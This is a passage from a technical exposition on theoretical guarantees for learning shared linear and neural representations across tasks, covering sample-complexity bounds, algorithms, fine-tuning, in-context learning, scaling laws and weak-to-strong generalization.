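The growth comes from the common tasks, because estimating each of their weight vectors leaves noise of variance about $1/n_1$ in every direction. This noise would do no harm if it were equal in all directions, but the random differences between directions grow as $\sqrt T$, while the signal from the one rare task stays the same size. This effect dominates once $T$ exceeds $n_1$.

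The upper bound requires each source task's sampled inputs to vary by comparable amounts in every direction, which is possible only if $n_1\ge d$. The matching lower bound also requires $n_1$ to be at least a constant times $d$, $k$ to be at least a constant times $\log T$, and $T$ to be no more than exponential in $n_1$. So for $k=2$ and very many tasks, the upper bound holds but has not been proved optimal. In simulations with $d=20$, $n_1=400$ and between 50 and 1,600 tasks, the error followed the new formula more closely than it followed an earlier bound that grows as $dT/n_1$.

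For someone assembling source tasks, only the least-covered direction matters. Adding another hundred tasks on the common feature leaves the 0.2 unchanged, while having ten tasks on the rare feature instead of one cuts it to 0.02.

### A fixed target

For a fixed target head, Du and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathrm{ER}\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^2d\log(\kappa n_1)}{c\,n_1T}+\frac{k^2}{c\,n_1}+\frac{k+\log\frac1\delta}{n_2}\right).$$

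In the worked example, ignoring the logarithm, the terms are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.1, which total 0.32 instead of 0.12. With about $d$ source tasks, the middle term is as large as the first, and adding more tasks barely helps.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, prove a fixed-target bound of order $k^2d/(n_1T)+k/n_2$ for a different algorithm, described below. The bound has no middle term but requires Gaussian inputs. The later rate from Cai and colleagues also removes the extra factor of $k$. With diverse tasks, $\lambda$ is about $1/k$, so the squared angle is of order $kd/(n_1T)$ when $n_1$ exceeds $k$. This limits the error for every target head at once. In the example, it lowers 0.2 back to 0.02.

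A fixed target is therefore not inherently $k$ times harder to learn than a random one. The extra factor of $k$ arises because the proof bounds the error in a single direction by $\mathrm{tr}(D)$, the sum of the errors over all $k$ directions.

The source term can't get much smaller than this. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that for any method there are feature spaces on which the squared angle is at least of order $kd/(n_1T)$, with probability at least $1/4$. A subspace of dimension $k$ takes $k(d-k)$ numbers to specify, and the data have to determine all of them.

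### How many examples each source task needs

Even and Massoulié (2025), in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, object that the requirement on $n_1$ defeats the purpose of learning the source tasks jointly. If every source task has well over $d$ examples, ordinary regression can already solve each one separately.

This is true of the source tasks but not of the target, which in the worked example has 100 examples for 1,000 unknowns and so still depends on the source tasks for its features. But the requirement excludes many practical cases, such as thousands of phones with a little data each. If the same 500,000 examples were spread over 5,000 tasks, each task would have only 100, and the theorem would not apply, even though the source term in its formula would still be about 0.02.

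The requirement turns out to come from the proof. Even and Massoulié analyse a joint fit in which the weight vectors also have a maximum length, and show that the average squared error of those vectors is of order

$$\frac{kd}{n_1T}+\frac{k}{n_1},$$

up to logarithms. So about $k$ examples per task are enough, provided there are well over $kd$ in total. With 5,000 tasks of 100 examples, the error is $0.02+0.1$, against 10 for separate regressions, and here the source tasks clearly do need each other. The result also covers other convex losses, such as the logistic loss for classification. One weakness is that the hidden factor doesn't shrink to zero with the noise, as $\sigma^2$ does in the main theorem.

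With fewer than $k$ examples per task, the joint fit can choose the wrong subspace. If each task has one noise-free example, the learner can nearly always find a head in a subspace perpendicular to the true one that reproduces the single output exactly. Only the limit on the head's length can prevent this. For Gaussian inputs and true weight vectors at the limit, a calculation shows that it does so in about 1% of tasks when $k=10$ and in one task out of 4,300 when $k=20$. Even and Massoulié prove that the number of tasks must grow exponentially with $k$, and that with fewer tasks, the data often fit a subspace perpendicular to the right one. The version that Du and his coauthors analyse has no limit on length, so any subspace would fit.

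A much simpler method avoids the problem. The *method of moments* of Tripuraneni and colleagues computes the matrix

$$\frac{1}{n_1T}\sum_{t,i}y_{t,i}^2\,x_{t,i}x_{t,i}^\top$$

and takes its $k$ leading eigenvectors as the features. An output tends to be large when the input is large in a direction that its task uses, so weighting inputs by the squared output makes the relevant directions stand out. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1, the matrix has expectation $2\Gamma+(1+\mathrm{tr}\,\Gamma)I$, where $\Gamma$ is the average of $\theta_t\theta_t^\top$ over the true weight vectors $\theta_t$. Its leading eigenvectors span exactly the shared subspace.

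The calculation doesn't use which examples belong to the same task. It works even with one example per task, which is too few to learn any single task, as long as there are well over $k^2d$ examples in total. For $k=10$ and $d=1000$, that means well over 100,000 tasks. This total is $k$ times what the lower bound suggests, and the method depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. For example, if the inputs are strings of $\pm1$ and every task's output is one of the bits plus noise, the squared output gives no information about which bit it was, so the expected matrix is the same in every direction.

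Cai and colleagues also give an upper bound for classification, using logistic models with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. It holds with as few as two examples per task and, when the tasks are diverse, again requires on the order of $k^2d$ tasks.

### Finding the best fit

The theorem also assumes that the learner has found the exact minimiser of the joint least-squares problem. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that this kind of problem is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every instance. The guarantee would be of limited use if the minimiser could not be computed.

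The difficulty seems much less serious for data that fits the theory's assumptions. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that with enough data, every local minimum of a slightly modified loss, within a region of reasonable weights, gives features close to the true ones. Gradient descent could then stop at any local minimum in that region and still find good features, although they note that a full proof of efficiency needs further checks on the shape of the loss. However, the result requires more than $k^4\max(T,d)$ examples in total, which for the worked example is ten million, 20 times what is available.

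In *Statistically and Computationally Efficient Linear Meta-representation Learning*, Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021) analyse an algorithm closer to practice, which alternates between fitting the heads on the current features and taking a gradient step on the features. They prove that it reaches nearly optimal error when the number of examples per task grows only as a power of $\log d$, and they note that several popular meta-learning methods use the same scheme. According to Even and Massoulié, algorithms of this type need well over $k^2$ examples per task and $k^2d$ in total, and a starting point that partly overlaps with the true subspace. The method of moments could supply such a starting point when the inputs are Gaussian.

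When $n_1$ is well above $d$, as the main theorem requires, an even simpler method works. Cai and colleagues reach their optimal rate by running a separate regression for each source task and extracting the $k$ leading directions of the resulting weight vectors. They first rescale the vectors, because correlated inputs skew the errors of the separate regressions in the same way, and averaging doesn't remove that skew. In a simulation with 204,800 tasks, the subspace error was 0.0054 with rescaling and stayed near 0.20 without it. Requiring this much data per task invites the first objection, but it also largely answers the second, because the learner no longer has to solve the hard problem.

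The table lists roughly what each method needs when the tasks are diverse, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples per source task | Total source examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact joint fit (Du and colleagues) | $d$ | $kd$ | No efficient algorithm in general |
| Exact joint fit, limited length (Even and Massoulié) | $k$ | $kd$ | No efficient algorithm in general |
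| Separate regressions, then leading directions (Cai and colleagues) | $d$ | $kd$ | Source inputs must vary comparably in all directions |
| Any local minimum (Tripuraneni and colleagues) | $k^4$ | $k^4d$ | Large total when $k$ is not tiny |
| Alternating minimisation (Thekumparampil and colleagues) | $k^2$ | $k^2d$ | Needs a reasonable starting point |
| Method of moments (Tripuraneni and colleagues) | 1 | $k^2d$ | Needs Gaussian inputs |

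## Nonlinear features, neural networks and pretraining

The main bound covers only features that are weighted sums of the raw inputs, which rules out deep networks. Du and colleagues extend it to nonlinear features, to linear features without a limit on their number, and to two-layer neural networks. The extensions need stronger assumptions about the inputs, and the last two also require the target task to be closely related to the source tasks.

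### Nonlinear features

In the nonlinear version, a representation still produces $k$ features, but $\Phi$ can be any class of functions. This generality requires all tasks to have the same input distribution. That condition holds when each task is to decide whether an ImageNet photograph belongs to a particular class, but not when moving from ImageNet to VOC07, whose photographs come from elsewhere.

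For linear features, the cost of learning the representation came from the $kd$ entries of a matrix. A general class has no such matrix, so Du and colleagues use the *Gaussian width*, which measures how well the members of a set can fit pure noise. For a set $K$ of vectors it is

$$\mathcal G(K)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\,\sup_{v\in K}\langle v,z\rangle .$$

The unit sphere in $m$ dimensions has a width of about $\sqrt m$, so the squared width works as a count of dimensions.

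The relevant set contains every pattern of errors that the learner could make on the source inputs. An error is the difference between a prediction from the learned features and one from the true features, so within each task it is a weighted sum of $2k$ features. Let $\mathcal F$ contain all such patterns, for every pair of representations in $\Phi$, scaled to length one. As in the linear proof, the fit can be wrong only to the extent that its errors line up with the noise, and the width limits how well they can. The result is

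$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ER}]\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\left(\frac{\mathcal G(\mathcal F)^2+\log\frac1\delta}{n_1T}+\frac{k+\log\frac1\delta}{n_2}\right).$$

If $\Phi$ is a finite class of size $M$, the squared width is at most of order $kT+\log M$. A network with a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has $\log M\approx 22$ million. If we ignore constants and the small $k/n_1$ part, about 220 million source examples reduce the source term to 0.1. These can come from many tasks or from many examples per task, whereas Baxter's guarantee required roughly a hundred million tasks. Counting bits may also greatly overestimate the width, because many settings of the weights give nearly the same features.

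A more serious problem is the number of examples the theorem requires per task. In each source task's sample, the variances and covariances of the features must be within 10% of their population values, for every pair of representations in $\Phi$ at once. With linear features, this takes on the order of $d$ examples. For the million-weight network, the obvious argument, a union bound over the pairs, gives a requirement of tens of millions of examples per task. A learner with that much data hardly needs the other source tasks. Even and Massoulié raised the same objection to the linear theorem.

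### Many features with small weights

A fixed $k$ also imposes a sharp cutoff on which directions count. Let $\Theta^*$ again be the matrix of true source predictors, and suppose it has 100 singular values proportional to $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1{100}$. The first ten directions carry 95% of the squared signal, but the matrix has rank 100, so the main theorem requires $k=100$. The diversity condition then fails badly, because the weakest direction carries only about 1/164 as much squared signal as the average direction.

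Du and colleagues therefore drop the limit on the number of features and penalise large weights instead. They add $\tfrac\lambda2(\|B\|_F^2+\|W\|_F^2)$ to the training loss, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This penalty, called *weight decay*, is standard in deep learning. Many pairs $B$, $W$ have the same product $\Theta$, and the smallest penalty among these pairs is $\lambda$ times the *nuclear norm* $\|\Theta\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of $\Theta$. Training therefore favours predictors that mostly lie along a few directions.

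The *intrinsic rank* measures how concentrated the predictors are:

$$r=\frac{\|\Theta^*\|_*^2}{\|\Theta^*\|_F^2}.$$

It equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero singular values are the same, and is smaller otherwise. In the example it is $5.19^2/1.635\approx16.5$.

The theorem assumes that the inputs of all tasks have the same covariance $\Sigma$. It also assumes that the target predictor comes from the distribution $\mathcal N(0,\Theta^*\Theta^{*\top}/T)$, which makes it a random weighted sum of the source predictors. The target then rarely depends on directions that the source tasks rarely use, so no separate diversity condition is necessary. For source predictors of length one, the bound is

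$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ER}]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt r\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n_1T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\|\Sigma\|}{n_2}}\right)+\zeta ,$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the inputs, $\|\Sigma\|$ is their largest variance in any direction, $\tilde O$ hides logarithms, and $\zeta$ is a remainder.

The comparison is with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a limit on the size of the weights. Trained on the target data alone, it has a bound of order $\sigma\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n_2}$. With plenty of source data, learning the representation gives a better bound if

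$$r\ll\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{\|\Sigma\|}.$$

The right side is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs vary substantially. For 1,000 uncorrelated inputs of equal variance it is 1,000, so an intrinsic rank of 16.5 reduces the number of target examples by a factor of about 61. If the $i$-th variance is proportional to $1/i$, the right side is about 7.5, which is below the intrinsic rank, so the theorem shows no gain. Ridge regression already benefits from the inputs varying mostly in a few directions. Raw photographs are probably closer to this second case, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

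Du and colleagues explain the saving in data as a reweighting of features. Suppose the source tasks have taught the learner to multiply feature $i$ by $b_i$, with larger values for more useful features. A limit on the size of the head then becomes a limit on $\sum_i(v_i/b_i)^2$, where $v_i$ is the final weight on the original feature. A weight on a feature with $b_i=0.1$ adds 100 times as much to this sum as the same weight on a feature with $b_i=1$. The learner can still use the first feature, but only if the target data strongly favour it.

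This theorem gives a much weaker guarantee than the main one. The error falls as $1/\sqrt{n_2}$ instead of $1/n_2$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With the sizes from the earlier worked example ($d=1000$, $T=100$, $n_1=5000$, $n_2=100$), unit noise and equal input variances, the main terms come to about 0.59, again without constants and logarithms, while always predicting zero gives an error of 0.5. The remainder $\zeta$ is even larger because it includes $r\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)/n_1=3.3$, which additional source tasks don't reduce. It becomes a lower-order term, as Du and colleagues describe it, only with far larger samples.

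However, the training problem is easier. When there are at least as many features as source tasks, the penalised loss has no bad local minima, so gradient descent from a random starting point reaches a global minimum. The version with a fixed $k$ has no such guarantee in general.

### Two-layer neural networks

The last extension covers two-layer networks $x\mapsto w^\top(B^\top x)_+$, where the ReLU function $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $B$ holds the input weights of one hidden neuron. All tasks share these neurons, but each task has its own output weights $w$. The learner trains on the source tasks with weight decay on both layers, then freezes $B$ and fits new output weights for the target task.

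Weight decay favors sharing neurons across tasks. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the scaling with the smallest penalty matters. At that scaling, the penalty is proportional to the norm of the neuron's input weights times the norm of its output weights across tasks. If 100 tasks use one neuron with the same output weight, the penalty is 10 times what it would be for a single task. With a separate neuron for each task, it would be 100 times as large, so sharing reduces the penalty by a factor of ten.

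The risk bound has the same form as before, with $\Sigma$ now describing the outputs of all possible neurons. For a network trained directly on the target, Du and colleagues give a bound with $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ in place of $\|\Sigma\|$ in the target term. Both are upper bounds, so the network trained from scratch might do much better than its bound. The saving in the main theorem is better supported because ordinary linear regression has a matching lower bound.

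The theorem also makes strong assumptions. The source data must come from a *teacher network* of the same form. The target must be a random mixture of the source tasks, so it uses only neurons that at least one of them uses. The learner must find the global minimum of the training loss. Du and colleagues cite a proof that a form of gradient descent can do this in a reasonable number of steps, but the network may have to be exponentially wide.

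### Many classes instead of many tasks

Practitioners often pretrain on one dataset with many classes rather than on many separate tasks. Du and colleagues remark that the main bound also applies to this case if the classes are diverse, meaning that the class weights in the network's last layer, which serve as the heads, cover all $k$ feature directions. This version of the bound uses squared error on labels coded as zeros and ones, whereas practitioners usually train classifiers with *cross-entropy*, a loss based on the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

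Image datasets may not have enough classes for this. ImageNet has 1,000, while the widely used ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so the class weights can't cover every feature direction. Language is more favourable because masked language modelling, which trains a network to fill in missing words, treats each of about 30,000 word pieces as a class. Typical networks have only 768 to 2,048 features. Zhao, Chen and Du analyse this case with cross-entropy in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (2022). They measure class diversity by the smallest singular value of the last layer, $\tilde\nu$, and prove that the downstream error due to pretraining falls as $1/(\tilde\nu\sqrt n)$ with $n$ pretraining examples. They still assume that one representation is ideal for both pretraining and the downstream task. With 30,000 classes, $\tilde\nu$ can easily be above zero, but it may still be small.

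Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, tested how the number of pretraining classes affects accuracy on new tasks. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on subsets of ImageNet with 1,000 to 100,000 photographs, divided among 2 to 1,000 classes. They froze the features and trained linear classifiers on six other datasets, including dog breeds, flowers, aircraft and indoor scenes. For a given number of photographs, accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of classes.

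The main bound predicts that many small classes work as well as fewer large ones, as long as the classes cover the features and each has enough examples. Zhang and colleagues instead treat classes as random draws, and obtain two error terms. One falls as one over the square root of the number of classes, and the other as one over the square root of the number of photographs per class. Balancing these terms makes the best number of classes grow as the square root of the dataset size. Choosing the number of classes this way raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points on average. New classes kept helping, which suggests that the earlier ones had not covered everything the target tasks needed, although even the largest subset was less than a tenth of ImageNet.

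### Frozen and fine-tuned features

The main objection to the theory is that it freezes the features, while practitioners usually fine-tune the whole network on the new task. With frozen features, more target data can't correct errors in the representation. In the worked example for the main theorem, the source term leaves an error of 0.02, so ordinary regression from scratch has the better guarantee beyond about 50,000 target examples. In their conference slides, Du and colleagues list refining the representation with larger target samples as future work.

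Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, go further and construct tasks for which frozen features are no better than having no source tasks at all. Lei and Lee are also authors of the original paper. In the construction, $k$ input directions have variance 1 and the other $d-k$ have a small variance $\varepsilon$. Each task's weight vector is the sum of two parts:

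$$\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}\,Bw+\delta .$$

All tasks share the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of $B$, which lies in the low-variance directions. The vector $\delta$ differs between tasks and lies in the high-variance directions. Both $w$ and $\delta$ are random unit vectors.

The shared part contributes variance $\tfrac12$ to the output, and the task-specific part contributes 1. A learner limited to $k$ features minimizes its error by keeping the high-variance directions, so even with unlimited source data, its features contain no information about $B$. It must then learn the shared part from scratch for each new task, and Chua and colleagues prove that its worst-case error is at least of order $\sigma^2d/n_2$. Fine-tuning on the target alone doesn't help, because the source training has already discarded $B$.

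Their alternative, AdaptRep, gives each source task its own adjusted representation and penalises large adjustments. With $\varepsilon=k/d$, $d=1000$ and $k=10$, the shared part of the weight vector has length 7.1 and the task-specific part has length 1. Treating the task-specific part as the adjustment therefore gives a smaller penalty, and the learner recovers $B$. For constant $k$ and $n_2$ of order $d$, the error is at most of order $\sigma/\sqrt{n_2}$. In simulations with $k=2$ and 1,000 source tasks, AdaptRep had a much lower error than the frozen method, and the gap grew as $d$ and $n_2$ increased together.

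This construction doesn't contradict the main theorem, because the theorem assumes that $k$ shared features are enough for every task, and these tasks need $2k$, with $k$ for the shared part and $k$ for the directions that contain $\delta$. A frozen learner with $2k$ features would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and with unlimited source data its error would be of order $2k\sigma^2/n_2$. For $d=1000$, $k=10$, unit noise and 10,000 target examples, ignoring constants, the frozen learner with 10 features has an error of 0.1, AdaptRep's guarantee is 0.01, and the frozen learner with 20 features has an error of 0.002. The construction therefore shows the problem with keeping too few features more than a weakness of freezing them.

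The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the task-specific parts point in many different directions, because a modest number of shared features can't cover them all. But the guarantee for AdaptRep requires $n_2$ to be well above $d$, so it has little bearing on few-shot learning. The recent DINOv3 results suggest that frozen features remain competitive when there are few examples.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

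A *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models, can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, prove that a simplified transformer can also learn a new task from a number of examples that depends on $k$ and not on $d$.

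In their setting, each task has two classes, whose inputs form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The centres are at distance $R$ from the origin, and for all tasks they lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. Given $n_2$ examples with labels $y_i=\pm1$, the model predicts the label of a new input $x$ from the sign of

$$\Big(\frac1{n_2}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2}y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}W\,x .$$

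The average in brackets is an estimate of $\mu$, and training on many tasks determines only the matrix $W$.

If $W$ compares the two vectors in all $d$ directions, the signal has size $R^2$, while noise in the estimate of $\mu$ contributes about $\sqrt{d/n_2}$. The signal stands out once $n_2$ is well above $d/R^4$. If $W$ keeps only the shared subspace, the noise shrinks to $\sqrt{k/n_2}$ and about $k/R^4$ examples are enough. For $d=10{,}000$, $k=100$ and $R=2$, that is about 6 examples instead of 625, ignoring constants and logarithms. Magen and Vardi prove that gradient descent finds a $W$ for which $k/R^4$ examples are enough, up to logarithms. A lower bound from earlier work shows that no method can do substantially better, even when given the subspace.

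This removes one weakness of the original theory, because the guarantee applies to the model that training produces, not to an assumed best fit. The transformer is simplified until its prediction is linear in $W$, which makes training a convex problem. Magen and Vardi also describe the amount of training data as independent of $d$, but this is true only for a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as $R/\sqrt d$. The number of tasks required is about $k$ divided by the square of this ratio, or $kd/R^2$. In the example, that is 250,000 tasks with about 2,500 examples each.

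*Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) studies more general transformers and treats in-context learning as learning an algorithm from many tasks. Its bound for the training tasks falls as $1/\sqrt{n_1T}$, where $n_1T$ is the total number of examples across those tasks. In the paper's experiments, however, performance on new tasks depended mainly on the number and complexity of the training tasks. Maurer and colleagues' bounds for randomly drawn tasks show the same difference between training tasks and new ones.

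### Does more pretraining data keep helping?

Experiments with large models show *scaling laws*, in which performance on new tasks improves steadily as pretraining data grow. In the main bound of Du and his coauthors, the source term falls as source data grow, but the improvement soon levels off. In the worked example, unlimited source data would lower the total from 0.12 to 0.10, and the remaining 0.10 would still fall as $1/n_2$. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, therefore go too far in arguing that earlier theory, including this work, can't explain scaling laws because its downstream error rates don't depend on the amount of pretraining data.

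Fukuchi and colleagues prove that source data can also improve the rate itself. With $n_1$ examples per source task, their bound on the target error is of order

$$\left(\frac{n_2}{\log n_2}\right)^{-\beta^*+O(1/(\log n_1)^{\gamma})},$$

where $\beta^*$ is the best exponent that any representation in the class allows for all tasks, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The exponent approaches $\beta^*$ very slowly. Even with $\gamma=1$, halving the correction means squaring $n_1$, for instance from a thousand examples per task to a million.

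The proof applies to a specially designed method, which chooses the features that allow the simplest possible heads on the source tasks, so it doesn't explain why ordinary pretraining follows scaling laws. The proof also requires strong conditions on the class of representations, and Fukuchi and colleagues say that finding concrete classes that satisfy them is an open problem. In their experiments, though, adding a complexity penalty to existing meta-learning methods reduced the number of target examples needed.

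### Learning from a weaker model

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper coauthored by Lee and Lei, uses a small number of effective dimensions to explain *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker one. It models the weak teacher and the strong student as linear regressions on $d_w$ and $d_s$ features, with an overlap of $d_{s\wedge w}$ dimensions. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and its error from that noise is proportional to $d_w$. After training on $N$ of the teacher's labels, the student's error from the same noise is proportional to $d_{s\wedge w}+\frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d_{s\wedge w})$. With $d_w=200$, $d_s=100$, an overlap of 10 and $N=1000$, this is 29 for the student, compared with 200 for the teacher. The student copies the teacher's mistakes in the features they share, but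 the teacher's other mistakes act like random noise and mostly average out.
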